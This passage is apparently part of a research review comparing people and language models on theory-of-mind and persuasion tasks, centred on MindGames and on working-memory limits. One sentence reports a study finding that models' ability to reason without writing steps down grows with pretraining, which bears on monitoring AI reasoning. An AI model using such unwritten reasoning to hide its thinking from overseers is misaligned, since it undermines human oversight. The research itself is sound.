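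The true value of e could be above 40 per cent, because knowing the target's three attitudes is enough to win. It could also be below 40 per cent, because that figure includes people who asked only for the bot's ranking. Moore and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could narrow the range by checking how often people won after learning all three attitudes.

### Other explanations for the human scores

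The split between people who never won and people who always did is partly due to chance, which weakens it as evidence for a memory limit. Someone with a 29 per cent chance of winning each game will lose three in a row 36 per cent of the time. Since people played 3.2 games each on average, many would have won nothing even if everyone had been equally good. The perfect records are harder to put down to luck, because the same person would win five out of five only about once in 500 attempts, so some players were much better than others.

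Differences in understanding could produce that split at least as easily as differences in memory. Someone who realises they should disclose only what helps their proposal can win every time, while someone who tells the target everything will always lose. Moore and colleagues suspect that people had "a hard time fully reading and understanding the instructions". Difficulty with the instructions would also be an auxiliary demand and would lower people's scores in both conditions, but giving them more room to store facts would not remove it.

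The effect of practice also favours this explanation. Some people began to win after their first game. Each game had a new cover story and a new set of effects, so they carried over mainly a method, and their working-memory capacity is unlikely to have grown between games. But practice can make a method easier to carry out, so the improvement does not rule out a memory load in the first game.

Low effort may also explain the human scores. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* reports that studies of online survey platforms have consistently found large proportions of low-quality responses. Moore and colleagues recruited only people who had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 95 per cent or more, and paid them the equivalent of 15 dollars an hour plus the bonus for winning. They also excluded games in which people wrote fewer than ten characters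 per message or spent less than five seconds per turn. These exclusions would remove people who were just clicking through, but not those who read carelessly.

Prolific's participants are generally attentive by the usual measures. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that they passed an average of 2.79 out of three attention checks, the highest of the four platforms compared. Passing such a check takes much less effort than planning eight messages, so this does not show that people tried hard at MindGames. Their behaviour in HIDDEN is better evidence of effort. People who had given up probably would not have made six appeals per game, although some may have found it easier to ask the bot a question than to study the panel.

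The timing of the experiment could explain why people did worse in REVEALED. The researchers had to collect the REVEALED games again after an error, so the two sets of human scores come from different periods. If the later players were less able or less attentive, as they may have been, the 7-point difference and the impossible value of e that results from it might have nothing to do with the panel. This would not affect people's lead over the models in HIDDEN.

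Moore and colleagues did not measure anyone's working memory or vary the load on it, so their data cannot show whether the people who lost had less capacity. In the follow-up, they leave open whether the differences between players reflect planning theory of mind, understanding of the task or something else. They propose checking whether people who do well at MindGames also do well on other tests of theory of mind. A correlation would support the game as a measure of social reasoning, but those tests may also place demands on memory.

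## How much does human theory of mind depend on working memory?

Psychologists have studied the memory demands of theory-of-mind tests by giving people extra things to remember and by changing the tests to reduce what they must remember. Extra load makes people slower and less accurate, but reducing the load has improved their accuracy much less. This is evidence against the idea that people would have won far more games of MindGames if they had had less to remember.

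### Adding a memory load

*Multitasking during social interactions in adolescence and early adulthood* (Mills, Dumontheil and colleagues, 2015) tested 28 adults and 33 adolescents, all female. Before each trial, participants saw one or three two-digit numbers to remember. They then heard an instruction such as "Move the large ball up" and chose an object from a set of shelves. The speaker, an avatar called the director, stood either on the participant's side of the shelves or on the far side, where a backing hid some of the objects. If the largest ball was hidden from the director, the correct choice was the largest one the director could see. Finally, participants picked out a number they had seen earlier.

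In a control version with no directors, a symbol showed whether the objects in certain slots were off limits. Participants had to ignore the same tempting ball, but they did so by following a rule, without having to consider what anyone could see.

Remembering three numbers instead of one lowered accuracy by about 10 per cent in adults and 15 per cent in adolescents. A trial counted as correct only if the participant got both the object and the number right, so some of this loss came from forgetting numbers. The load reduced accuracy by a similar amount in the control version of the task, so there was no sign in the accuracy scores that it impaired perspective taking in particular.

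Reaction times in Mills and colleagues' study are thin evidence that taking another person's perspective needs more memory than following an equally awkward rule. When a director was present, the heavier memory load slowed people down only if the director's view differed from their own. But in their statistical model, the load added about 185 milliseconds in those trials and almost as much, about 173 milliseconds, in the equivalent control trials. The difference between the director and control conditions arose mainly because people were about 138 milliseconds faster under load when the director shared their view, and it is hard to see why remembering more numbers would speed anyone up.

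Lin, Keysar and Epley had reached a stronger conclusion in *Reflexively mindblind* (2010), using a live version of the director task. People with lower working-memory capacity were worse at using what they knew about the speaker to interpret an instruction, and a heavy load led to more errors when the correct choice depended on the speaker's view. Mills and colleagues object that the study had no control version, so the load might have made it harder to ignore any tempting object, whatever the reason for ignoring it.

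Qureshi and Monk (2018), in *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, used a heavier load. Their 54 students saw a room with red dots on one or both side walls and an avatar facing one of the walls. They had up to two seconds to say whether a given number matched the number of dots that they, or the avatar, could see. In half the trials, the student and the avatar saw the same dots. Under load, students also had to remember a string of letters only one letter shorter than the longest they could reliably recall.

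The load had a large effect on errors (partial η² = 0.42, which means it accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in errors not due to other factors in the analysis). Qureshi and Monk's results also allow a rough estimate in percentages. They assume that a student either succeeds in answering from their own perspective, with probability C, or fails and may then answer automatically from the avatar's perspective, with probability A. If the two views match, both routes lead to the right answer. If they differ, the automatic route leads to an error:

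P(correct when views match) = C + A(1 − C)

P(error when views differ) = A(1 − C)

The load lowered the average value of C from 0.55 to 0.28 and the average value of A from 0.64 to 0.54. Putting these averages into the equations gives the following approximate accuracies:

| | No load | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Views match | 84% | 67% |
| Views differ | 71% | 61% |

The load apparently did the most harm when the two views were the same, so there was no conflict to resolve. On those trials, students under load also made more errors about the avatar's view than about their own. Qureshi and Monk take this as a sign that working out what someone else can see uses working memory. They acknowledge that the students may instead have needed working memory to count the dots and compare the total with the given number. Counting would be an auxiliary demand, and it would explain why the load impaired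 performance even on the easy trials.

*Cognitive Load Disrupts Implicit Theory-of-Mind Processing* (Schneider, Dux and colleagues, 2012) reported that load may also affect how people track beliefs without being asked to. These experiments show that people reason less well about someone else's view when their working memory is busy, but they do not show that social reasoning is unusually dependent on working memory.

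### Is there a separate working memory for social information?

Participants in these experiments also had to remember numbers or letters, whereas a persuader in MindGames has to keep track of what another player knows and wants. Meyer and Lieberman suggest that people may handle this kind of information with a partly separate system, which they call social working memory.

Certain brain regions become active when people think about others' beliefs, traits and intentions. In earlier studies, activity in several of these regions fell when participants had to remember digits while judging a character's intentions or empathising with someone. But when Meyer and Lieberman used brain imaging during their friend-ranking task, where the load itself was social, activity rose with the number of friends being ranked, both in these regions and in those that usually support working memory.

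If Meyer and Lieberman are right that social working memory has a separate system, remembering digits could impair social reasoning by drawing resources away from that system, while tracking too many beliefs and desires could overload it directly. The load in the director task would then be a poor guide to the load in MindGames. But differences in brain activity don't measure capacity, and Meyer and Lieberman note that social and non-social loads affect behaviour similarly. People make more errors as a story embeds more beliefs inside one another, just as they do when they have digits to remember. This similarity is more useful than the difference in brain regions for estimating how many games someone might lose because of a load.

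### Reducing the memory load

Reducing memory load comes closer to what the argument about MindGames requires, since that argument concerns how people would do with more working memory than they normally have. Colombo, Bremer and colleagues (2020) tried this in *What Was His Name, Again?*, using a false-belief task for adults. In their story, three brothers are in a bedroom with a ball. Mark puts it in a box and goes to the kitchen. James moves it to the closet and goes to the bathroom. Luke then accidentally kicks it behind a wardrobe and cannot get it out. One question is where Luke thinks James will look. The answer is the closet, because Luke knows that James did not see the ball go behind the wardrobe. Two harder questions add a further belief, such as where Luke thinks James thinks Mark will look.

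The researchers divided 90 students equally into three groups. One group read the story once, and another watched a video performance of it twice. The third group learned the brothers' names from pictures before watching the same video twice. Learning the names first improved memory for the story. Out of nine questions about who did what, readers answered about 5.1 correctly, and the students who had learned the names answered about 8.4.

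Better memory did not make the students reliably more accurate about beliefs. Across the groups, 67 per cent answered the easier belief question correctly, but only 36 per cent got at least one of the two harder questions right. With 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 20 percentage points, but not a dramatic one. Many students who remembered the story almost perfectly still got the harder questions wrong.

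Memory did affect how students explained their answers. Among those who had learned the names, 50 per cent referred to what a character knew or thought, compared with 22 per cent of readers. In the researchers' analysis, better memory for the story accounted for this difference. Yet students who gave such explanations were not reliably more accurate (r = 0.16). Colombo and colleagues conclude that a test that counts only correct answers can miss some of people's reasoning about minds. A memory load may hide social reasoning, as Moore and colleagues suspected, but people who show more of this reasoning do not necessarily score higher.

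Older adults often do worse than younger adults on theory-of-mind tests. Colombo and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Maylor and colleagues, who asked three groups with average ages of 19, 67 and 81 to explain lies, jokes and sarcasm in short stories. Scores fell with age. Older adults still did worse in a second experiment that removed the need to remember the story, so forgetting the details was not the whole reason for their lower scores.

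Cho and Cohen (2019), in *Explaining age-related decline in theory of mind*, tested theory of mind without requiring participants to answer a question about beliefs. They compared 49 younger adults with 49 older adults (average age 69). Participants watched a child put an animal in one of two boxes and leave the room. The animal then moved to the other box, either while the child was away or after the child returned. An eye tracker recorded which box participants looked at as they waited for the child to approach one.

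Participants spent 35 per cent of their looking time on the empty box when the child wrongly believed the animal was there, and 10 per cent when the child had seen it move. This difference was similar in both age groups, and the data were about four times as likely if age made no difference as if it did. Cho and Cohen conclude that older adults can still track beliefs, and that other demands of ordinary tests lower their scores.

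That supports the general point about auxiliary demands but provides little evidence about working memory. The older group did worse on tests of switching between tasks and on one test of suppressing a habitual response, but the two groups had similar digit spans. If age had not reduced the older group's working memory, a lighter memory load can't explain why they did as well as the younger adults.

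The evidence from children is no clearer. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* describes two earlier studies of digit span and children's understanding of beliefs about beliefs. In one, children with longer digit spans did better on the belief questions. In the other, the relationship was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for age and vocabulary (r = 0.13). Even a strong correlation would not show whether memory helps children understand beliefs or only helps them follow the questions.

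### The Multi-Order Theory of Mind test

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024; revised journal version January 2026) is the largest comparison of people with models to include a memory control. Street, Siy and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, and 20 true-or-false statements about each story.

Half of the statements concern mental states. Street and colleagues define a statement's order as the number of mental states it involves, counting the reader's own judgement as the first. A claim that Anna knows something is second-order, and a claim that Ben believes Anna knows it is third-order. The test goes up to the sixth order. The other statements are factual controls, which contain two to six simple claims to match the orders of the mental-state statements. Answering them requires only recall.

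The researchers collected answers from 29,259 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read one story twice and judged a single statement, so nobody could improve with practice. The story stayed on screen with the statement for some people and disappeared for others. If people were failing because they forgot the story, leaving it in view should have helped.

| Human answers | Story gone | Story visible | p |
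|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state statements | 88.6% | 92.1% | 0.311 |
| Factual statements | 95.7% | 99.3% | 0.056 |

Neither improvement was statistically significant. The gap between the two kinds of statement also stayed at about seven points whether or not people could see the story, so something other than remembering the text evidently made the mental-state statements harder. This counts against explaining human errors simply by limits on storage. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because someone looking at the story still has to work out who believes what about whom.

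This is also weaker evidence than a sample of 29,259 people suggests. The models gave one answer to each statement, so Street and colleagues reduced the human answers to a majority vote of about 52 people per statement. The percentages in the table are therefore shares of statements that the majority got right. If removing the story cut each person's chance of answering correctly from 90 to 70 per cent, the majority would still almost always be right and the score would hardly change. A majority vote could hide a large effect of memory on individuals. The researchers have published the human data, so anyone could check for such an effect by comparing individual answers with the story present and absent.

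The majority vote also affects the comparison with models. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, and Google's Flan-PaLM, a model tested in February 2023, did best of the five models:

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

The order-by-order tests, identical in both versions, showed no significant difference between GPT-4 and adults at the sixth order, although according to both abstracts GPT-4 exceeded adult performance there. The percentages correspond to 52 correct answers out of 56 for GPT-4 and 46 out of 56 for people. These answers came from only 14 statements, each tested under four conditions, so two unusual statements could have produced most of the gap. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order,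 where people did better.

Street and colleagues suggest that the grammar of sixth-order statements may place a load on people that does not affect GPT-4. Moore and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation for MindGames. This would help explain why GPT-4 scored higher than people at the sixth order, but that lead may not exist. People also did better at the fifth order than at the fourth, which one would not expect if each additional mental state used up more of a limited memory.

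The models also had an advantage, because every prompt contained the full story, while the memory control let only some of the human participants see it as they answered. Street and colleagues nevertheless matched the human answers given from memory with the models' answers to the same wording, and described the two conditions as exactly the same. The mismatch probably made little difference to the overall scores, since people did nearly as well without the story. GPT-4 had no opportunity to write out intermediate steps, because the researchers took its answer from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as the next word.

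### How large could the effect be in MindGames?

A rough calculation can connect these findings to the 56-point gap between people and o1-preview in REVEALED. To win, a persuader had to disclose two of the nine available facts and withhold two others. If these four decisions were independent and equally difficult, people's win rate of 22 per cent implies that they made each one correctly about 69 per cent of the time, because 0.69 to the fourth power is about 0.22.

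The next table shows how often people would have won without memory load, if the load had caused some of their wrong decisions. A loss of one tenth matches the effect on adults in the director task, and a loss of one fifth matches the largest effect in the dot task.

| Correct decisions lost to memory load | Accuracy per decision without the load | Win rate without the load |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 22% |
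| One tenth | 76% | 34% |
| One fifth | 86% | 54% |
| 27 per cent | 94% | 78% |

On these assumptions, memory load could account for 12 to 32 points of the gap. The lower figure is more plausible because the students in the dot task had to answer within two seconds while remembering almost as many letters as they could, whereas MindGames players could keep looking at the facts. Memory load would explain the whole gap with o1-preview only if it lowered human scores by more than either experiment found.

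The estimate is lower if people's mistakes tended to occur in the same games, as they would if some players misunderstood the game. In the extreme case, a player either gets all four decisions right or fails the whole game. If memory load then made people lose a tenth of the games they would otherwise have won, removing it would raise the success rate only from 22 to about 24 per cent.

A more basic reason to treat these figures with caution is that the director and dot tasks show what happens when people have less working memory available than usual, not what would happen if they had more. If a task already fits within normal capacity, a second task will disrupt it but extra capacity will not help. The studies that reduced the load are a better guide to the effect of extra capacity, and they found either small gains in accuracy or no detectable gain.

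MindGames also requires a longer chain of reasoning than any of these tests. Moore and colleagues write that in HIDDEN, a persuader must realise that the target may have different information and values, identify what they need to find out, think of questions, decide when they know enough, and choose what to disclose. Small losses at each stage could add up to a large one. The tests of perspective taking and false belief mostly involve a single judgement, so they can't measure how quickly such losses accumulate over eight messages.

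MindGames is less demanding than a strategic game in which two people are each trying to see through the other. Its rational bot is naive, so a persuader doesn't need to model the bot's beliefs about the persuader. In a strategic game, a player who wonders what an opponent expects them to do has another layer of beliefs to keep track of. Street and colleagues cite computer simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents that reason through more layers gain an advantage in negotiation, but these simulations don't measure how a memory load affects people who attempt such reasoning.

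The most important difference may be that Mills and colleagues had told participants in the director task to use the speaker's position to decide which object to move. The load interfered with applying that instruction. Nobody told MindGames players to ask about preferences or keep quiet about a rival proposal. If the load stopped some of them from working out that they should, its effect could be much larger than the table suggests, and an experiment that gives participants the method in advance would not detect it.

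## Do reasoning models have working-memory limits of their own?

Moore and colleagues' claim that reasoning models have no working-memory demands is nearly right about storage, but storage is only part of working memory. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), every model had near-perfect recall on ten tasks from research on human memory, including digit span. Models still make mistakes when similar facts interfere with one another, when they must take several dependent steps without writing anything down, and when their own reasoning grows very long. Many systems also delete a model's private reasoning between messages.

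### How text serves as memory

A language model is a stack of layers, all of which run once for each token it produces. The layers use earlier text through an operation called attention. As Gong (2026) explains in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, the model computes a score for every earlier position relative to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what the earlier positions contain. This lets it draw on any fact in its context window.

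However, the amount of computation in one pass is limited. The models Gong studied have between 6 and 48 layers, and a model doesn't gain layers when a problem gets longer. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the one before, only a limited number of steps can fit into one pass.

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in pairs:

| Swap | The ball is now under |
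|---|---|
| None yet | Cup 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Cup 2 |
| 2 and 5 | Cup 5 |
| 3 and 4 | Cup 5 |
| 3 and 5 | Cup 3 |

The last swap moves the ball only because the ball had reached cup 5 by then. A model that writes out the right-hand column needs just one easy step per swap, even for a thousand swaps. In each pass, it looks up the ball's latest position and the next swap, works out the new position and adds it to the text.

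A model that must answer at once has to do all this inside its layers. It can use fewer layers by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on, so that four swaps take two rounds and a thousand take ten. But its number of layers is fixed, and if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is correct, any fixed number will be too few once the list of swaps is long enough.

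*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) shows that written reasoning gives a model memory as well as extra computation. The paper compares written reasoning with a design that runs through the same layers repeatedly but carries forward only a small internal state. Both designs add computation, but only written reasoning leaves a growing record. The proof concerns P-complete problems, the hardest that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). A model can solve these problems with written reasoning of polynomial length, but the small-state design cannot if a standard conjecture holds.

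These results describe idealised models, and written notes do not help with every task. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting a row of identical items. Every model with a measurable limit eventually lost count, half of them by about 50 items and the best at 627. For 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, the median effect of turning it on was zero, although it used 224 times as many tokens. A note such as "twenty so far" doesn't help a model that can't tell which item was the twentieth, whereas a person with a pencil could tick off each item.

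Reasoning did help with tasks in which the model could name the running result and find it again, such as tracking moving objects. MindGames is this kind of task, since a fact like "proposal B raises public trust" is easy to write down and look up.

Dai and Fan also had two models count while carrying out a second task, much as Baddeley and Hitch's students reasoned while remembering digits. In all five runs, following a chain of references from one item to the next cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting limit to 67 per cent of its usual value. Control tasks of similar length left it at 90 per cent or more. But most other second tasks had no reliable effect, and Dai and Fan say they cannot tell whether the two tasks shared a limited resource or interfered in some other way.

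### Tracking beliefs in a single pass

Ackerman tested how load affects social reasoning by having 28 models released since May 2024 play a text game. The model plays A, with B as a teammate and C and D as opponents. Each scenario describes people putting objects into containers, moving them, and entering or leaving the room. It ends by naming a player who will have to say what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask another player what a container holds or tell another player what one holds, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing anything.

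| Task | What the model has to work out | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | Whether its own information may be out of date | Ask the teammate if so, otherwise pass |
| Teammate Knowledge | Whether the teammate missed a change | Tell the teammate if so, otherwise pass |
| True vs False Belief | Whether an absent teammate's belief is still correct | Tell the teammate if it is not, otherwise pass |
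| Teammate vs Opponent | Whether the player in need of information is on its side | Help a teammate, but not an opponent |

Ackerman tested the models in two ways. In one, they gave only their action, and because the first token determined the action, they had to decide in a single forward pass. In the other, they could reason in writing first. Choosing at random between the two plausible actions would give a score of 50 per cent. Ten people recruited from AI alignment discussion groups did well on all four tasks, which showed that the game was playable, but Ackerman does not use their results for detailed comparisons with the models.

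The next table gives average single-pass scores for seven of the more capable models. The right-hand column comes from a control in which Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed.

| Task | Story | List of knowledge and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | 53% | 92% |
| Teammate Knowledge | 89% | 98% |
| True vs False Belief | 64% | 97% |
| Teammate vs Opponent | 61% | 77% |

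According to Ackerman, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task when they answered immediately. The individual results contradict this, because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90 per cent on Teammate Knowledge. On True vs False Belief, GPT-5.2 scored 98 per cent and the other six models scored between 53 and 63 per cent.

Ackerman varied the load by lengthening the stories. Adding irrelevant events made little consistent difference to single-pass scores, but adding changes in what someone knew or believed lowered them. Ackerman sees this as suggestive evidence that models use "something akin to limited-capacity working memory" within a pass.

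The limit on computation explains the result equally well. The whole story stays in the context window, so the model doesn't have to remember it, but each change of belief adds a step that depends on the previous ones, like another swap of the cups. A rule of thumb could also explain the result. In some of the harder stories, an object is taken out of a container and put back while the teammate is outside, so the teammate's belief becomes false and then true again. A model that tells the teammate whenever something has moved would get simple stories right and these wrong, regardless of its memory capacity.

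Another control supports the explanation based on dependent steps. When Ackerman asked six of the models only what a mistaken teammate believed, they were right 99.7 per cent of the time. So they could work out a belief from the story, and the list had shown that they could choose an action once they had the belief. They did much worse when they had to do both before producing a token.

Written reasoning lets a model do these one after the other, and with it the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks. But reasoning models still lost accuracy when there were more changes of belief to track, and irrelevant events now affected them too. Ackerman suggests that the extra description gave them more opportunities to become confused while reasoning.

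Self Knowledge was the task that models got right only with written reasoning. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and the model's character leaves while everyone else stays. The question is what the box contains. The model should ask B, because someone may have moved the apple. GPT-5 did not ask when it had to answer at once. When it could reason first, it wrote that the others could have moved things, then asked B.

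This failure probably has little to do with memory. When Ackerman asked the six models whether they knew for certain what the container held, only 61.5 per cent of their answers were right, even though the question didn't require them to choose an action. Load also had no effect on reasoning models in this task. Without written reasoning, the models seem not to have accounted for the possibility that things could change in their absence. Written reasoning gives them a chance to do so, but it doesn't always help. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length that a brick must still be in the basket because the story did not mention anyone moving it.

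In HIDDEN, o1-preview and o3 seldom noticed that they lacked information and asked for it, even though both could reason in writing. One difference is that Ackerman's game lists asking as one of three possible actions, much as the menu that helped o1-preview in MindGames did.

The limits on what models can work out in a single pass may also be changing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing down their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

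### Finding a fact and using it

In early 2024, one group gave GPT-3.5 the n-back task, which involves comparing each item with the one n places back, and concluded that its working memory held about three items, similar to people's. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) offered another explanation. Weak models' errors were consistent with doing a different task, such as comparing each item with the one just before it instead of the one two places back. GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and drift to another as its mistakes accumulated.

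Gong's October 2026 study avoided this build-up by showing the models the correct answers to all earlier items. It tested 15 models, none of them reasoning models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A sensitivity of zero means that a model cannot tell matches from non-matches, and the models' median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4 and 0.52 at n = 6.

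Most mistakes involved letters that had appeared in nearly the right place. In the two-back version, models wrongly reported a match for 79 per cent of letters that had appeared one place too early or too late, but for only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters. Oberauer's participants made similar errors with word lists.

Gong then examined the models' internal workings to find the cause of the errors. When a model missed a true match, the parts of it that mattered most for the task were attending to the correct letter in all but 7 to 16 per cent of cases, depending on n. Making attention more selective raised sensitivity by a median of only 0.05, whereas partly erasing the identity of all the other letters raised it in 42 of 43 tests, by a median of 0.60. The models had located the correct letter, but the other letters interfered when the models used it to judge whether there was a match.

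Outdated information can interfere in the same way. Someone who has learned a friend's new phone number may keep recalling the old one, which psychologists call proactive interference. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of competing items multiplied. Context window length did not explain the decline.

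*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares proactive interference, in which old information disrupts memory for the new, with retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts memory for the old. Larger models resisted retroactive interference better, but size accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted proactive interference. Reasoning models resisted retroactive interference well but were the worst at resisting proactive interference. People in comparable experiments usually have more trouble keeping the old association than learning the new one.

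A persuader in MindGames faces some proactive interference, because the bot's ranking can change after a disclosure and the old ranking stays in the conversation. But eight messages can contain only a few outdated rankings, whereas the severe failures in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* occurred at interference levels of 200 or more. Interference is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of lost games.

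The near-perfect scores on digit span are compatible with all these failures, because repeating a list that is still in view requires no selection between competing items. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related objection to memory tests for models: people see the items one after another and have to hold them in mind, while a model has all the items in its context and can look them up. Tasks that require constant updating don't solve this problem because, as *WMIP* (2026) points out, a correct answer cannot show whether a model kept track of the current state or worked it out again from the text.

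Long reasoning can also make earlier information harder to use. In one experiment, *TriggerBench* (2026) gave a reasoning version of Qwen3 an instruction to follow later, then had it solve a competition mathematics problem before the instruction applied. The model followed the instruction about 76 per cent of the time after roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but only 40 per cent of the time after 50,000. The instruction and all the reasoning were still in the context. Harder problems produced longer reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

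### What a model keeps between messages

A person can think of a number and answer questions about it without saying what it is. An ordinary chatbot has trouble with this because its only record of the conversation is the text. If it never writes the number down, it has nothing to look up on the next turn.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) demonstrates the problem with five games of Bulls and Cows played against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. One player picks a five-digit number and scores the other's guesses. If the number is 12345, for example, the guess 12385 has four digits in the right place. In every game, ChatGPT said it had chosen a number but later contradicted its own scores, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns.

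A player with no number in mind can avoid contradictions by giving only scores that all fit at least one possible number, but this means checking every earlier score on every turn. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated players that did this on most turns and ignored the earlier scores on the rest. Even a low error rate per turn can add up over a conversation. A player that checked the earlier scores on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games, and this rose to 41 per cent of games for a player that checked on 80 per cent of turns.

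In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli and colleagues proved that a model relying only on the public conversation cannot hold a fixed secret, such as the word in hangman, and answer consistently with it unless the conversation already determines the secret. The model can do so if it writes the secret in its private reasoning and the system keeps that reasoning for later turns.

Systems differ in whether they keep a model's reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's systems ordinarily discard it, but Kocakir and Ugurdag report that developers can now choose to keep it. Anthropic's interface removed it for earlier Claude models and keeps it by default for newer ones.

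If a persuader in MindGames loses this reasoning, it loses its plan. A model might work out on its first turn that it should praise proposal A, criticise C and never mention B, but send only the praise. On the next turn it would have the proposals and the messages, but not the plan. It could work the plan out again because the plan, unlike a secret number, follows from facts in the conversation. But it would have to repeat the work, with a new chance of error each time, whereas a person can remember deciding to keep quiet about B.

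In HIDDEN, o1-preview was already giving away facts too freely in its first message, when it had no earlier reasoning to lose. Lost reasoning therefore cannot be the main cause of its poor performance.

### Does more reasoning raise theory-of-mind scores?

If written reasoning simply gives a model more memory, it should help most with questions that require keeping track of the most information. If reasoning models have limits of their own, the benefit should shrink or disappear once questions become demanding enough.

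*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. The team does not include the n-back study's author. HiToM uses stories with deceptive characters and asks questions involving up to four nested beliefs. ToMATO uses conversations and asks about up to two. ToMBench covers a wide range of emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. All three give the model the full story or conversation, so they test computation more than elicitation. Each cell below shows the score without reasoning, then the score with it.

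| Models | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

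Reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench and worse in every comparison on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed. Only the Qwen rows compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so differences in the other rows may have causes other than reasoning.

One result does look like a memory limit. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest, but the setting made almost no difference on the two benchmarks with less deeply nested beliefs. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were also mostly in very long responses, which were more common when a question involved more nested beliefs. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning harms theory of mind on complex questions.

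But the researchers also limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters in English, the length at which DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked. If the limit included the reasoning, many of those responses may have ended before the model gave an answer. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B scored 70.6 per cent when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, compared with 48.1 per cent when they did not. A token limit is a kind of memory limit, but one that the experimenter imposes.

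HiToM's format caused further trouble, because the model has to pick its answer from a long list of options. Without the list, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1 to 62.9 per cent with reasoning on, but fell from 55.7 to 51.0 per cent with reasoning off. Removing the list therefore turned reasoning from a disadvantage of about eight points for Qwen3-8B into an advantage of about twelve. The list is an auxiliary demand, and here it lowered the scores of the reasoning models more.

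Reasoning could still help when the load was greatest. On the questions with four nested beliefs, Qwen3-32B answered 107 correctly with reasoning and 97 without. Only 58 questions were answered correctly both ways, so the model got 49 right only with reasoning and 39 right only without it.

A second paper, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), is more favourable to reasoning. It compares Claude's performance with reasoning on and off. Both versions got full marks on Sally-Anne stories and differed little on stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. On a test that asks about several nested mental states as well as plain facts, Claude scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 92 per cent without. The gain on the mental-state questions came entirely at the third of five levels, and both versions were perfect at the fourth and fifth,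 so the gain did not grow or shrink steadily with load.

Reasoning made the largest difference on 14 questions based on familiar tests with one detail changed. Claude's published scores on these average 71 per cent with reasoning and 50 per cent without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues think the model could already solve such problems, and that reasoning made it more likely to reach the solution. But with or without reasoning, Claude failed all four questions in which a container was transparent or an object lay on top of something instead of inside it.

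A modest gain in reliability can produce a large gain on some benchmarks. FANToM, for example, gives credit only if a model answers a whole set of questions about a conversation correctly. De Haan and colleagues also reviewed FANToM scores for older models, published by Kim and colleagues in 2025, in which GPT-4o got 11.1 per cent of sets right and DeepSeek-R1 got 37.9 per cent. If each set had six independent questions, accuracies of about 70 and 85 per cent per question would produce roughly these scores, because 0.70 to the sixth power is about 0.12 and 0.85 to the sixth power is about 0.38.

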